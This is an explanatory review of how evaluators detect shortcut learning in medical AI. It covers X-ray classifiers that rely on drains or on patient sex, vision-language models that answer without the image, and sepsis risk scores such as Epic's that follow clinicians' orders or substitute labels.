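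A model can encode information without using it to make predictions. In *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space*, Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025) trained networks to detect effusion on two sets of 10,000 X-rays. In one set, all but 50 images showed either a woman with effusion or a man without it, so sex was an almost perfect proxy. In the other, the four combinations of sex and diagnosis were equally common. On a balanced test set, the network trained on the skewed data was much less accurate on its worst combination than the other network was on its own worst. Yet probes could predict the patient's sex from the two networks about equally well, with AUROCs of 0.924 for the skewed data and 0.909 for the balanced data.

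Probes can also show where in a network a proxy takes effect. Boland, Goatman and colleagues (2024), in *There Are No Shortcuts to Anywhere Worth Going*, located the layers where several shortcuts appear. They found that a shortcut's visual complexity correlated with the depth at which it appeared and with how much the model relied on it. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In!*, applied a related method to MedCLIP. They attached 17 probes at successive depths of its image network and trained each to predict pneumothorax, not drains. They compared the probes' confidence (the distance of the predicted probability from 0.5) on images with and without drains.

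The model's confidence stayed low for the first 13 blocks of the network and then rose, most of all for images with pneumothorax. The researchers connect this with earlier experiments on artificial cues, in which a coloured square took effect in late layers and noise across the whole image took effect in early ones. A drain, like the square, occupies a small part of the image. But confidence rose at the same depth for pneumothorax patients without drains, so the timing does not show that the drain caused the rise. The measure also counts a confident "no" the same as a confident "yes", so the model's greater confidence on images that show a drain but no pneumothorax is weaker evidence that it relies on the drain than a higher rate of false alarms would be.

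The final probe had an AUROC of 0.840 for images with drains and 0.812 for images without. The gap is far smaller than the one Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found, but the two may not measure the same thing. The subgroup counts suggest that Pedersen and colleagues compared pneumothorax images with drains only to other images with drains, and those without drains only to other images without. If so, the proxy cannot help the model rank images within either group, as with the pneumonia scores within a single hospital, and a model that relied heavily on drains could still show a small gap.

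Errors in the drain labels could also account for part of the gap. People had labelled the drains in images with pneumothorax, but a classifier had labelled the rest. Of five images that the team inspected, three were labelled "no drain" but visibly contained one. Five images are too few to estimate an error rate, but if drains raise the model's score, each drained image wrongly placed in the undrained group lowers that group's AUROC.

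### When detectors disagree

An audit that uses only linear probes may miss information that a network stores in a less accessible form. *ShortKit-ML* (Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues, 2026) presents a software package with more than 20 methods for detecting shortcuts, and tests 13 of them on chest X-ray embeddings, the lists of numbers into which a network converts images before making predictions. The package treats an attribute as a possible shortcut if the embedding contains information about it beyond what the diagnosis provides. The formula for this condition is I(E; A | Y) > 0, where I is mutual information, E is the embedding, A is the attribute and Y is the diagnosis.

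On CheXpert, six to eight of the 13 methods detected the patient's sex, depending on the network, and six or seven detected race. These counts overstate the evidence, because three of the methods also flagged the attribute in artificial data where it had no effect. Of the other ten methods, three to five detected sex and three or four detected race.

Probes easily detected sex but failed to detect race, while a clustering method and fairness measures flagged both. Cajas and colleagues conclude that the networks store race in a more scattered or non-linear form, and that an audit based on probes could wrongly clear a model. Their evidence from a second dataset, MIMIC-CXR, is weak. Five methods flagged race there, perhaps the same five that the paper says tend to flag clinical data. Those are three that always raise an alarm, the clustering method and a test based on frequencies. The frequency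 test also flagged all the artificial data with 512 dimensions, so it may flag any data with that many dimensions or more, and at least one of the networks produces embeddings with 768. The case for race on MIMIC-CXR may therefore depend on the clustering method alone. The conclusion could still be right, since networks trained to identify race could do so even from knee X-rays.

The researchers say that finding an attribute in an embedding does not show that the model relies on that attribute. They recommend investigating further when several methods agree. Agreement helps only if the methods make different mistakes, so the three that always raise an alarm should not count.

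### Concept vectors and sparse autoencoders

Looking inside a network can also help an evaluator who has few or no examples of a proxy. In *Ensuring medical AI safety*, Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025) start with a small set of images that contain a known artefact, such as a pacemaker. They train a linear classifier to distinguish the network's activations for these images from its activations for images without the artefact. The classifier's weights form a concept activation vector h. Any other image x, with activations a(x), gets an artefact score of h·a(x). A person inspects the highest-scoring images, corrects their artefact labels and retrains the classifier. This procedure could find mislabelled drains like those in the MedCLIP study. The choice of layer matters, because the vectors for pacemakers worked in layers near the output but failed in earlier ones.

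A sparse autoencoder needs no examples of the proxy. It is a separate network that learns to reconstruct the activations of the model being examined from a few active "features", drawn from a much larger set. Ideally, each feature corresponds to something a person could name. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, a study from the interpretability company Goodfire, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) applied this method to RAD-DINO, a chest X-ray network. Their autoencoder had 12,288 features, of which 64 were active at a time. They kept the 120 that best separated training images with pneumothorax from those without. A large language model then described what each feature highlighted and scored from 0 to 10 how likely the feature was to represent something other than evidence of pneumothorax.

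Without any drain labels, the language model gave 38 features a score of at least 8. These included features for chest drains, heart monitor leads, text printed on the image and the image's border. This is a promising way to search for unlisted proxies, but the test was easy. The researchers had selected training images in which every pneumothorax patient had a drain and nobody else did, so features for drains were bound to separate the two groups well. They also told the language model to look for medical equipment.

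The audit shows only that the features exist in the network. To get evidence that a classifier relies on them, Fel and colleagues trained one with a penalty for using them. Accuracy in the worst of the four combinations of drain and disease was 33.3% without the penalty, but in several cases with the penalty it matched or exceeded the 56.0% of a classifier trained on balanced data. Each combination had only 25 test patients, so one patient changes its accuracy by four percentage points.

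### Saliency maps and OSCAR

A saliency map, or heatmap, colours the parts of an image by their estimated influence on the prediction. Some methods calculate how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly. Another common method, Grad-CAM, uses the activations of a late layer and gives a coarser map. A heatmap that highlights a ruler beside a mole can alert a developer to a proxy.

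Heatmaps are less useful for finding a proxy that nobody suspects, because they show which part of an image matters but not what it is about that part that matters. A chest drain crosses the lung, so a map that highlights the lung could mean that the model is detecting either the drain or the disease. Some proxies also have no particular location. In the pneumonia study by Zech and colleagues, most regions of an X-ray were enough on their own to identify the hospital, so a heatmap might show nothing unusual. Achara and colleagues add that inspection relies on people being able to see the cue, but networks can recognise sex or race from features that clinicians cannot reliably identify.

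Pahde and colleagues provide some evidence that heatmaps can miss artefacts. They trained a network to detect melanoma on photographs that contained rulers and, in some cases, a dark circle that the researchers had added to imitate the view through a microscope. When they grouped the images by heatmap similarity, those with the circle, which was always in the same place, formed a distinct group. Images with rulers were scattered among the others, and formed a group only when the researchers compared influence scores from an inner layer. The team also tested chest X-rays that they had brightened. A map of the network's inner features did not clearly show the change, but grouping the images by influence scores revealed it easily. The team knew which artefacts to look for, so a search without that knowledge might find fewer. A person must also decide whether an unusual group reflects a proxy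 or a rare but valid sign of disease.

Achara and colleagues developed a method called OSCAR to locate a proxy without requiring anyone to recognise it. It compares three networks: the one under audit, one trained for the same diagnosis on balanced data, and one trained to predict the suspected attribute, such as sex. The method has four steps:

1. Produce a heatmap for every test image with each network, and divide the maps into regions.
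2. Rank the regions of each map by average influence, then take each region's median rank across all images.
3. Use the balanced network's ranking to predict the rankings of the other two, and keep the differences between the predicted and actual ranks.
4. Calculate the correlation between the two sets of differences. A high positive value indicates that the audited network departs from the balanced one towards the regions that reveal the attribute.

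For the network trained on almost perfectly skewed effusion data, the correlation was between 0.90 and 0.92, depending on how the researchers divided the image. It fell towards zero as they added more men with effusion and women without it. Mapping each region's contribution to the correlation also shows where the proxy may lie. In chest X-rays, it appeared to be spread across the image, which the researchers suggest may reflect the shadow of breast tissue.

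OSCAR gives stronger evidence than a probe because its result changed with the network's reliance on sex, while the probe's result hardly changed. The evidence is still correlational, since two networks can use the same region for different reasons. OSCAR also needs aligned images, labels for the suspected attribute, and enough data to train a balanced network.

### Shortcut testing

Brown and colleagues change how much a network encodes an attribute and measure the effect on its errors. They focus on age, a difficult case because age is a risk factor for many diseases, so a model that uses it is not necessarily wrong. They count an attribute's effect as a shortcut only if it makes the model less fair without considerably improving its performance.

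The researchers start with a network in which a feature extractor turns the image into activations and a "head" predicts disease from them. They add another head that predicts age from the same activations. During training, they update the extractor using the combined gradient ∇L(disease) + λ∇L(age), where L is the prediction error and λ scales the gradient from the age head.

When λ = 0, the age head doesn't influence the extractor, so the extractor trains as it would in an ordinary model. A positive λ makes the extractor encode more about age. A negative λ reverses the age gradient, so the extractor changes to make age harder to predict. Brown and colleagues trained 125 models, using 25 values of λ with five random seeds each.

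To measure how strongly each model encodes age, the researchers froze its feature extractor and trained a new linear probe to predict age. A larger prediction error, in years, means less encoding. To measure unfairness, they fitted two logistic curves that relate a patient's age to the chance that the model flags the patient, one for patients with the disease and one for patients without it. Their measure, called separation (s), is the average steepness of the two curves, ignoring sign. If s is zero, neither sensitivity nor the false-alarm rate rises or falls steadily with age. Over Δa years, performance changes by a factor of about e^(sΔa), so an s of 0.01 corresponds to a change of about 10.5% per decade.

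Finally, they excluded models with an AUROC below 0.8 and calculated the rank correlation between age error and separation. If models that encode less about age are fairer, the correlation is negative.

| Task and training data | Difference in mean age between patients with and without the condition | Rank correlation | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effusion, original data | 3.1 years | −0.224 | 0.016 |
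| Effusion, association with age strengthened | 11.2 years | −0.668 | < 0.001 |
| Effusion, association with age removed | about 0 | 0.116 | 0.22 |
| Acne, compared with other skin conditions | 18.6 years | −0.177 | 0.075 |

The researchers strengthened or removed the association by excluding selected patients from the effusion data. As it should, the test showed a strong correlation in the strengthened set and none that they could distinguish from chance in the balanced set.

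The same experiment shows that how well a model encodes age is a poor measure of how much it uses age. The researchers compared models whose probes predicted age with similar errors, between 8.5 and 9.5 years. Models trained on the balanced data had an average separation of 0.0016, or a performance difference of 1.6% per decade of age. Those trained on the strengthened data averaged 0.0384, or 47% per decade. Models that encoded age about equally well could therefore be almost perfectly fair or seriously unfair.

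Varying how strongly the acne model encoded age had no significant effect on unfairness, even though the model had seemed likely to use age as a shortcut. Acne patients were much younger than the others, the model encoded age strongly, and it was less sensitive to acne in older patients. Brown and colleagues suggest other explanations for such gaps, including differences in how a condition looks and too few examples from some groups. The contrast with effusion is less clear than it appears, because the correlations for acne (−0.177) and for the original effusion data (−0.224) are close, although only the second is significant at the usual 5% level.

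They also tested whether race acted as a shortcut in detecting an enlarged heart. Models that encoded more information about race tended to be less fair (correlation 0.469, p < 0.001). The correlation is positive here because a higher encoding score means more information about race. Some models that encoded less about race were fairer and just as accurate.

Shortcut testing requires the training data and repeated retraining, so it is a tool for developers, and a hospital that has bought a finished product cannot use it. The result describes a training set-up rather than one particular model, and D'Amour and colleagues found that models from the same set-up can differ. The test shows whether a shortcut is present but does not measure the size of its effect. Changing how much a model encodes about age is also not quite the same as changing age alone, because making age harder to predict may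 remove signs of disease that vary with age. On the original effusion data, models that encoded less about age were slightly fairer but also less accurate.

### Changing the proxy in the input

A counterfactual test changes only the suspected proxy and compares the model's predictions for the same patient. The effect of a drain is the model's score with the drain minus its score without it, averaged over many patients. This average is close to zero for a classifier that ignores drains.

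An evaluator can insert a drain by copying one from another X-ray. Pahde and colleagues describe a way to automate part of this, using a concept vector and a heatmap together to outline the artefact so that the evaluator can paste the outlined pixels onto clean images. Images without pneumothorax are particularly useful, because any rise in the pneumothorax score after a drain is added is an error. Removing a drain is harder, since the evaluator has to fill the gap with plausible lung. With health records, the evaluator can edit an entry, as D'Amour and colleagues did when they moved patients' records to a different time of day.

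An image generator could instead produce both versions of an X-ray, one with a drain and one without. It might blend the tube in more realistically, but if it learned from images in which drains and collapsed lungs usually occur together, adding a drain may also alter the lung. Generated images may also have a recognisable contrast, as Zhang and colleagues found. Both images in a pair should therefore come from the generator, so that any trace it leaves appears in both.

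Masking tests whether a model can make its prediction without seeing the organ of interest. The evaluator blacks out the lungs, for example, and measures the AUROC on what remains. A value well above 0.5 shows that the model responds to information elsewhere in the image, but not how much the model relies on it when the lungs are visible. Some of that information may be legitimate, since a large pneumothorax can push the heart to one side. The outline of the mask can also reveal the size and shape of the lungs.

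A serious objection to all these tests is that edited images may be unnatural, so the model's response to them may be a poor guide to its behaviour with real patients. A pasted drain may have sharp edges, and a black rectangle over the chest resembles nothing in the training data. A control edit partly answers the objection. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, blacked out the region a radiologist had marked as showing the finding. For comparison, they blacked out a region of the same size in a corner or at a matching position in the anatomy. If both edits are equally unnatural, any difference between their effects must come from what they hide.

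Researchers can also edit the activations instead of the pixels. Fel and colleagues describe swapping the part of one patient's activations that lies along the drain direction for the corresponding part from another patient. The new value comes from a real image, but the resulting combination might not occur for any real image. The test also depends on having the right direction. If the direction carries signs of disease as well as the drain, the swap changes both.

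### Withholding the image

Vision-language models accept an image together with text, such as a question and a short case history. The text can act as a proxy for what the image shows, and withholding the image tests how well the model can answer from the text alone. In *The Illusion of Readiness* (2025), Gu, Fu and colleagues tested six models on multiple-choice questions from two medical journals, the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) and *JAMA*. They also selected 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed were impossible to answer without the image.

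| Questions | GPT-5, with image → without | Gemini 2.5 Pro, with image → without | OpenAI o3, with image → without |
|---|---|---|---|
| NEJM | 80.9% → 67.6% | 80.0% → 65.0% | 80.9% → 67.0% |
| *JAMA* | 86.6% → 82.9% | 84.8% → 74.9% | 84.8% → 82.7% |
| 175 that need the image | 66.3% → 37.7% | 67.4% → 37.1% | 61.7% → 37.7% |

GPT-5 kept 96% of its accuracy on the *JAMA* questions without the images. This does not prove that it relied on anything improper, because a good doctor can sometimes make a diagnosis from the case history alone. On the 175 questions, which are a better test, GPT-5 scored 66% with the image and 38% without it, while guessing among the five options would give 20%. Gu and colleagues suggest that the models had memorised questions or learned which answers are common. GPT-4o scored 3.4% on the same questions without the image because it often declined to answer, which is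 the safer response. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

Changing the answer options gave more evidence about the source of the remaining accuracy. Without images, GPT-5's score on the 175 questions fell from 37.7% to 32.0% when the researchers reordered the options, and to 20% when they replaced all the wrong options with irrelevant ones. A model that could infer the diagnosis from the text should have scored higher with irrelevant options, because they are easier to reject. With images, the same replacement raised GPT-5's score from 66.3% to 90.9%.

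In another test, the researchers replaced the images in 40 questions with images that made a different option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%. They consider this a sign of brittle associations between images and answers, but acknowledge that the new images may have been harder. GPT-5 still gave the newly correct answer about half the time, so it did make some use of the image.

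A model's accuracy without the image depends on how the evaluator withholds it. *Polish Medical Visual Question Answering* (2026) did not tell models that an image was missing, because an earlier study had found that accuracy fell markedly when the prompt told models to guess without one. A fall to chance is also ambiguous. In *LiteMedCoT-VL* (2026), where chance was 25%, removing the image reduced the accuracy of one small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, from 53.9% to 36.5%. Two other models fell to 21.9%, apparently because they defaulted to the same answer position.

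These defaults make it harder to define image use by what happens when the image is removed. *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (2026) counts a model as visually reliant if its prediction changes when the image is absent or uninformative. That rule does not distinguish losing evidence from switching to a default answer. In the audit by Lotfinia and colleagues, Qwen3-VL-32B with no image kept 64.3% of its previously correct answers on whether an X-ray showed a given finding. Given random noise or a photograph of a cat instead, this model and two others that used the image answered "no" whenever they answered at all, and kept between 25.1% and 41.3%. Another of the three, Gemma-4-26B, usually refused to answer about the cat because there was "no chest".

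Lotfinia and colleagues avoid unnatural inputs by swapping in another patient's X-ray while keeping the question the same. The new patient has either the same label for the finding, so the correct answer stays the same, or the opposite label, so the answer should change. The table gives the share of originally correct answers that changed.

| System | Changed after same-label swap | Changed after opposite-label swap |
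|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 22.3% | 53.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 25.7% | 48.4% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 23.9% | 53.5% |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 13.6% | 15.0% |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 0% | 0% |
| Image-only classifier | 17.7% | 59.5% |

LLaVA-Med-7B, a medical model, answered "yes" to every question regardless of the image. Mistral's answers changed about as often when the label stayed the same as when it changed, so they did not follow the finding. The other systems used the image, but kept about half their correct answers when the finding appeared or disappeared. Some of this is ordinary error, since a system can examine the new X-ray and still misread it.

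Accuracy alone could not have revealed these differences. On 452 questions in which the finding was always present, a text-only model scored 91.8%, higher than the multimodal systems that used the image, because it nearly always answered "yes". On the questions that require the image, the best multimodal system beat the text-only model by 10.4 percentage points in balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity.

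Swapping real images tests whether a model uses the image, but not which part of it. If an image of a pneumothorax patient with a drain replaces one of a healthy patient without a drain, the disease and the drain both change, so a model that detects only drains passes the test. To test for the drain, an evaluator would need to swap in disagreement cases, such as a patient with a drain and no pneumothorax. The researchers did check one possible proxy, the direction of the X-ray beam. When they considered only swaps between images taken from the same direction, all the systems stayed in the same categories.

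A model's confidence cannot replace these tests. Lotfinia and colleagues found that systems were no more confident when a correct answer depended on the region that a radiologist had marked. *Conviction Without Evidence* (2026) tested how easily pressure changed a model's diagnoses on 60 Italian exam questions, with either the real image or a blank one. A false claim that others agreed on a different answer changed 94.4% of diagnoses with the real image and 98.1% with the blank one. Vague expressions of doubt changed fewer diagnoses, but more with the real image (62.5%) than with the blank one (51.8%).

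## How can one tell that a risk score follows clinicians' actions or a substitute label?

Hospitals also use models that estimate risk from a patient's health record instead of an image. A record contains both measurements of the patient, such as blood pressure, and evidence of what the staff decided to do. Any unusual test order, like the late-evening blood tests in the kidney study, is a sign of a doctor's concern, whatever the result. A model trained to predict a disease can therefore score well by detecting that a doctor already suspects it.

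Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021), in *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, use the term "clinician-initiated data" for non-routine test orders, prescriptions, referrals and diagnoses. The term excludes routine orders and all test results. Suppose a doctor worries about a heart attack and orders a troponin test, which detects heart damage. The result is normal, and she rules one out. A model that relies on the order may still rate the patient as high-risk, so this patient is a disagreement case.

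The timing of a laboratory test can predict a patient's survival better than its result. In *Biases in electronic health record data due to processes within the healthcare system* (2018), Agniel, Kohane and Weber studied 272 kinds of laboratory test at two Boston hospitals. For 233 of them, knowing only that the test had been ordered helped predict whether the patient would survive. They could compare timing with results for 174 tests, and timing predicted survival more accurately for 118 of these. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues note that patients with an abnormal white blood cell count are, on average, more likely to survive three years than patients with a normal count taken at an unusual hour.

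Developers sometimes supply this information deliberately. In *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics*, Do, Rockenschaub and colleagues (2026) gave their models flags showing whether each measurement was missing. They note that such flags carry clinically meaningful information about testing but may also encode a particular hospital's habits.

An evaluator can check whether a risk score follows clinicians' actions by testing only the predictions the model made before clinicians acted, or by measuring how well a model can predict the label from those actions alone. To check the label as well as the model, the evaluator can compare the score with a measure closer to the intended target.

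### Discarding predictions made after clinicians acted

Much of the evidence concerns sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection in which organs begin to fail. Prompt treatment saves lives, but the early signs are vague. Epic Systems includes a sepsis model in its health record software, which serves 54% of patients in the United States, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors* (2024). The first version of the model scores each hospital patient from 0 to 100 every 20 minutes. Its inputs include antibiotics, which doctors give once they suspect an infection.

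Doubts about the model became prominent when Wong, Otles and colleagues published *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021). They tested the model on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan's hospital and found an AUROC of 0.63. At the hospital's alert threshold, the model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis.

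A time-cut test measures how much of a model's performance comes from predictions made too late to help. The evaluator chooses a moment in each patient's stay, discards later predictions and measures how well the earlier ones rank patients. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, applied the test to 77,582 hospitalisations at the same hospital, of which 3,766 (4.9%) involved sepsis. They treated an order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test as a sign that a clinician had recognised the problem. A blood culture tests for microbes in the blood, and lactate rises when tissues lack oxygen. They gave each patient the highest score the model produced before the cut.

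| Predictions counted | AUROC | Sepsis patients flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the first sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The first row is weak evidence of early warning, because it includes scores from after the sepsis was established. The second is a less fair test than it looks, because in 84.8% of the sepsis cases a clinician had placed one of the orders before the patient met the criteria. In the last row, the flagged patients were no more likely to have sepsis than the average patient. Discarding only the scores from after the blood culture order reduced the AUROC most, from 0.62 to 0.53, while discarding only those from after fluids reduced it to 0.61.

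These falls do not prove that the model relied on the orders, because patients are also less ill earlier in their stay and the model has less data then. At the first sign of treatment, the median sepsis patient had 22 laboratory and medication orders on record, compared with 79 when the criteria were met. Kamran and colleagues used two controls to separate these explanations.

First, they divided the sepsis patients into five groups by the number of orders on record when treatment began. In every group, the model did worse before treatment than before the criteria were met, so a shortage of data could not fully explain the gap. The gap narrowed as the number of orders rose, which suggests that a shortage of data explained part of it. A weakness of this control is that it measures the amount of data by counting orders, which are themselves clinicians' actions, so a patient with many orders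 may already have worried several doctors.

The second control was a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographic facts and past visits, but no orders. Its AUROC fell from 0.60 before the criteria were met to 0.51 before treatment, a drop of 0.09, while Epic's fell by 0.15. If the simple model's drop reflects the greater difficulty of early prediction, only the remaining 0.06 suggests reliance on clinicians' orders. This division is rough, since the two models differ in other ways and a nursing score may reflect a nurse's concern. The orders also contributed little. Even before the criteria were met, when many orders were on record, Epic's model was only 0.02 better than the simple one.

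The scoring method may also account for part of the result. Do and colleagues point out that a patient with more predictions has more chances of a high one. If scores were independent random numbers, the probability that a patient with n scores had a higher maximum than a patient with m scores would be n/(n + m). In the Michigan data, the median patient without sepsis stayed 86 hours, enough for about 258 scores, while the median sepsis patient met the criteria after five hours, or about 15 scores. With random scores, the AUROC would be about 0.05 instead of 0.5. Real scores change slowly from one reading to the next, so the effect is much weaker, but it still lowers the AUROC.

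It matters only if the patients without sepsis kept all their scores while those with sepsis lost their later ones. The published figures suggest this happened, because they imply that the model flagged about a fifth of the patients without sepsis under all three cuts. One remedy is to give each patient without sepsis an artificial cut-off, taken from a randomly chosen sepsis patient. When Do and colleagues did this with their own model, its AUROC rose by 0.08 on intensive care data from Berlin and by 0.04 on American data. The true AUROC of Epic's model before treatment may therefore be somewhat above 0.47, but even with a correction of that size, the model would still give poor early warning.

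In reply, an Epic spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review that other organisations using the same model with different workflows had reported that patients received antibiotics about 40 minutes sooner and had 44% lower odds of dying from sepsis. The mortality figure comes from comparing patients before and after one introduction of the alert. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, consider that comparison highly prone to bias, because it identified sepsis from billing codes, and staff on the lookout for sepsis may have recorded milder cases.

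The second figure has better support. ContagionLive's *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics* describes a trial that randomly assigned whether staff received Epic's alerts, with 598 emergency patients in the final analysis. The systematic review *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* reports that the alert and an automatic message to a pharmacist together cut the median time to antibiotics from 3.0 to 2.3 hours. Patients also spent more of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital (a median of 24.1 days, compared with 22.5). This is good evidence that the combination of alert and message helped. It does not contradict the time-cut test, since a message to a pharmacist can speed up treatment that a doctor is already considering.

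### Training a model on clinicians' actions alone

The actions-only test measures how well a model can predict an outcome without measurements of the patient's body. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues used billing records from 42.9 million admissions to 973 American hospitals. A bill lists what the hospital did, such as two troponin tests and a chest X-ray, but not the results or the patient's vital signs. They trained one network on demographics, a second on demographics and details known at admission, and a third on all of these plus the first day's charges. They compared the third network with published models that used full records, including laboratory results and clinical notes.

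| Outcome | AUROC, charges from the first day | AUROC, full records |
|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Stay of seven days or more | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.71 | 0.77 |

An AUROC of 0.89 for hospital deaths does not show that a model measures illness, because predictions based on billing data can reach the same AUROC. The researchers propose the AUROCs from billing data as a benchmark that a model should exceed before its developers claim that it can guide decisions about individual patients.

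The gap between the two columns is an imprecise measure of what laboratory results and vital signs add. The published models came from two hospitals and had a full 24 hours of data, whereas the billing model had only half an hour of data for a patient admitted at 11.30 p.m. Age and admission details also account for much of the billing model's performance, so the 0.89 does not come entirely from clinicians' actions on the first day. And a high score from actions alone does not show what a model with both kinds of data relies on. A developer could get a clearer answer by training three models on the same patients, one with actions only, one with measurements only and one with both. If adding the measurements to the actions barely improved the predictions, the combined model would give doctors little information that their orders didn't already reflect.

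The same study found that a network trained only on heart attack patients predicted their outcomes better than the general network. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues suggest that an action can mean different things in different settings. A troponin order distinguishes patients who may be having a heart attack from other arrivals, but nearly all patients already known to have had one get the test, and departures from usual care are more informative for them. A model that relies on actions may therefore lose accuracy when a hospital uses it on a narrower group than it was trained on.

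### Comparing the score with something closer to the target

To show that the label is wrong, the evaluator needs a label-swap test, which checks the same score against a different measure of the target. Neither of the previous tests can show this.

The best-known example of a substitute label is a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. It was meant to identify health need but was trained to predict the cost of care. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined it in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019). Black and White patients with the same score had similar costs, so the researchers also compared the score with the number of chronic conditions each patient had. At the score that automatically qualified patients for the programme, Black patients had 4.8 conditions on average and White patients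 had 3.8. Care for Black patients cost about $1,800 less a year than care for White patients with the same number of conditions, so a model that accurately predicted cost underestimated Black patients' need. If equally ill patients had been equally likely to qualify, the Black share of those who qualified would have risen from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The algorithm had learned to predict its label well, and changing the label largely solved the problem. When the label combined cost and health, the excess illness among Black patients at a given score fell by 84%. The measure of need was also imperfect because it counted only diagnosed conditions, so patients with poor access to care may be sicker than their count of conditions would indicate.

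The first Epic sepsis model had a similar gap between target and label. In Malcom's article *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers behind the 2021 validation explains that Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and set its onset at the time when a clinician intervened. A model trained on that label learns to predict sepsis that clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised it. Epic had reported AUROCs between 0.76 and 0.83, but the AUROC was 0.63 in the 2021 validation, which used a clinical definition of sepsis. The change of label explains part of the fall, although the patients and the range of predictions counted also differed.

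Dutta and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by testing one model on the same 198,494 hospital visits under three definitions of sepsis. They used the second version of Epic's model, which they had trained on the Sepsis-3 definition. Its AUROC was 0.89 for Sepsis-3, 0.94 for a definition that American hospitals use in quality reports, and 0.85 for one designed for public health surveillance. The number of cases ranged from 2,366 to 5,832 depending on the definition. A higher AUROC under one definition does not show that the definition is right, and the researchers could not tell which patients truly had sepsis without reading their charts.

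The Sepsis-3 definition shows how a label that looks clinical can depend on clinicians' actions. It requires a suspected infection and organ failure, and researchers infer the suspicion from the patient's record. In one recent version, the patient must have had a culture of blood or another body fluid and at least two doses of antibiotics, starting between 72 hours before and 24 hours after the culture order. The patient's organ failure score must also have risen by at least two points between 48 hours before the suspected infection and 24 hours after it. If no one orders the culture or the antibiotics, the patient is labeled as not having sepsis, even if they have it.

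The timing of this label is also doubtful. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, Weissman, Hubbard and colleagues (2025) gave 153 clinicians at three medical centres descriptions based on eight real cases of sepsis. On average, the clinicians would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the Sepsis-3 onset time (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 8.8). A model that predicted the onset perfectly and alerted at that moment would therefore be seven hours late on average. The study used only eight cases, and clinicians may be readier to treat when reading a short description in a survey than when working on a busy ward. But even 5.3 hours, the lower end of the interval, is a long delay for a disease in which hours matter.

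### What has improved in the newer Epic model

Epic released the second version in 2022. It replaces the original formula with a large set of decision trees and uses Sepsis-3 instead of billing codes as its label. Each hospital can retrain it on local records. Dutta and colleagues list medication and procedures among its inputs, so it may still draw on clinicians' actions.

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the updated model on 227,091 visits to four American health systems that had each retrained it. They repeated the time-cut test, discarding every prediction made after the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture. The last column of the table is based on a threshold that catches 60% of sepsis patients.

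| Health system | Median stay without sepsis | AUROC before sepsis criteria | AUROC before clinicians acted | Flagged patients who developed sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.7 days | 0.82 | 0.80 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 1.0 days | 0.85 | 0.82 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.2 days | 0.90 | 0.89 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.2 days | 0.92 | 0.90 | 20% |

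The AUROC fell by no more than 0.03 when the researchers discarded the later predictions. The new version also outperformed the old one on the same patients at every site, both before the criteria were met and before clinicians acted. This is the strongest evidence that Epic has reduced the problem.

The improvement is smaller than a comparison with the earlier 0.47 suggests. On these patients, the old version had an AUROC of up to 0.84 before patients met the sepsis criteria, far above the 0.62 that Kamran and colleagues found. The new study included people who visited an emergency department and went home, many of whom are easy to tell apart from patients with sepsis. Their short stays also gave the model few chances to produce a high score by accident, so the bias that probably lowered the earlier result may have raised this one. The two health systems with the shortest stays have the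 highest AUROCs. Wong and colleagues offer a different explanation, that sepsis is easier to predict when it begins outside the hospital. They also had to exclude some patients who met the criteria within an hour of arrival, before a blood count was available. These patients made up 30.1% of the sepsis cases at Michigan.

*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, a June 2026 preprint by Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, shows how much a model's measured performance depends on the scoring method. They tested the new version, without local retraining, on 31,951 hospitalisations in the Boston area. The AUROC was 0.86 when they took each patient's maximum score, and 0.62 when they judged each hourly prediction by whether sepsis followed within eight hours. The second method compares each patient only with others who have been in hospital equally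 long. About 24 in 25 alerts were false under this method, compared with six in seven under the first. Retraining might have improved both results. The hourly figures are more relevant to a nurse who receives alerts throughout a shift.

Dutta and colleagues also repeated the time-cut test and reported no significant loss of performance before clinicians recognised sepsis. For Sepsis-3, this result is not very reassuring, because they had already set the onset at the first culture or antibiotic, so discarding predictions made after those orders removed almost none. Under the quality-reporting definition, whose onset does not depend on orders, performance fell slightly. When they discarded predictions made after the first lactate order, the AUROC for Sepsis-3 fell from 0.89 to 0.75.

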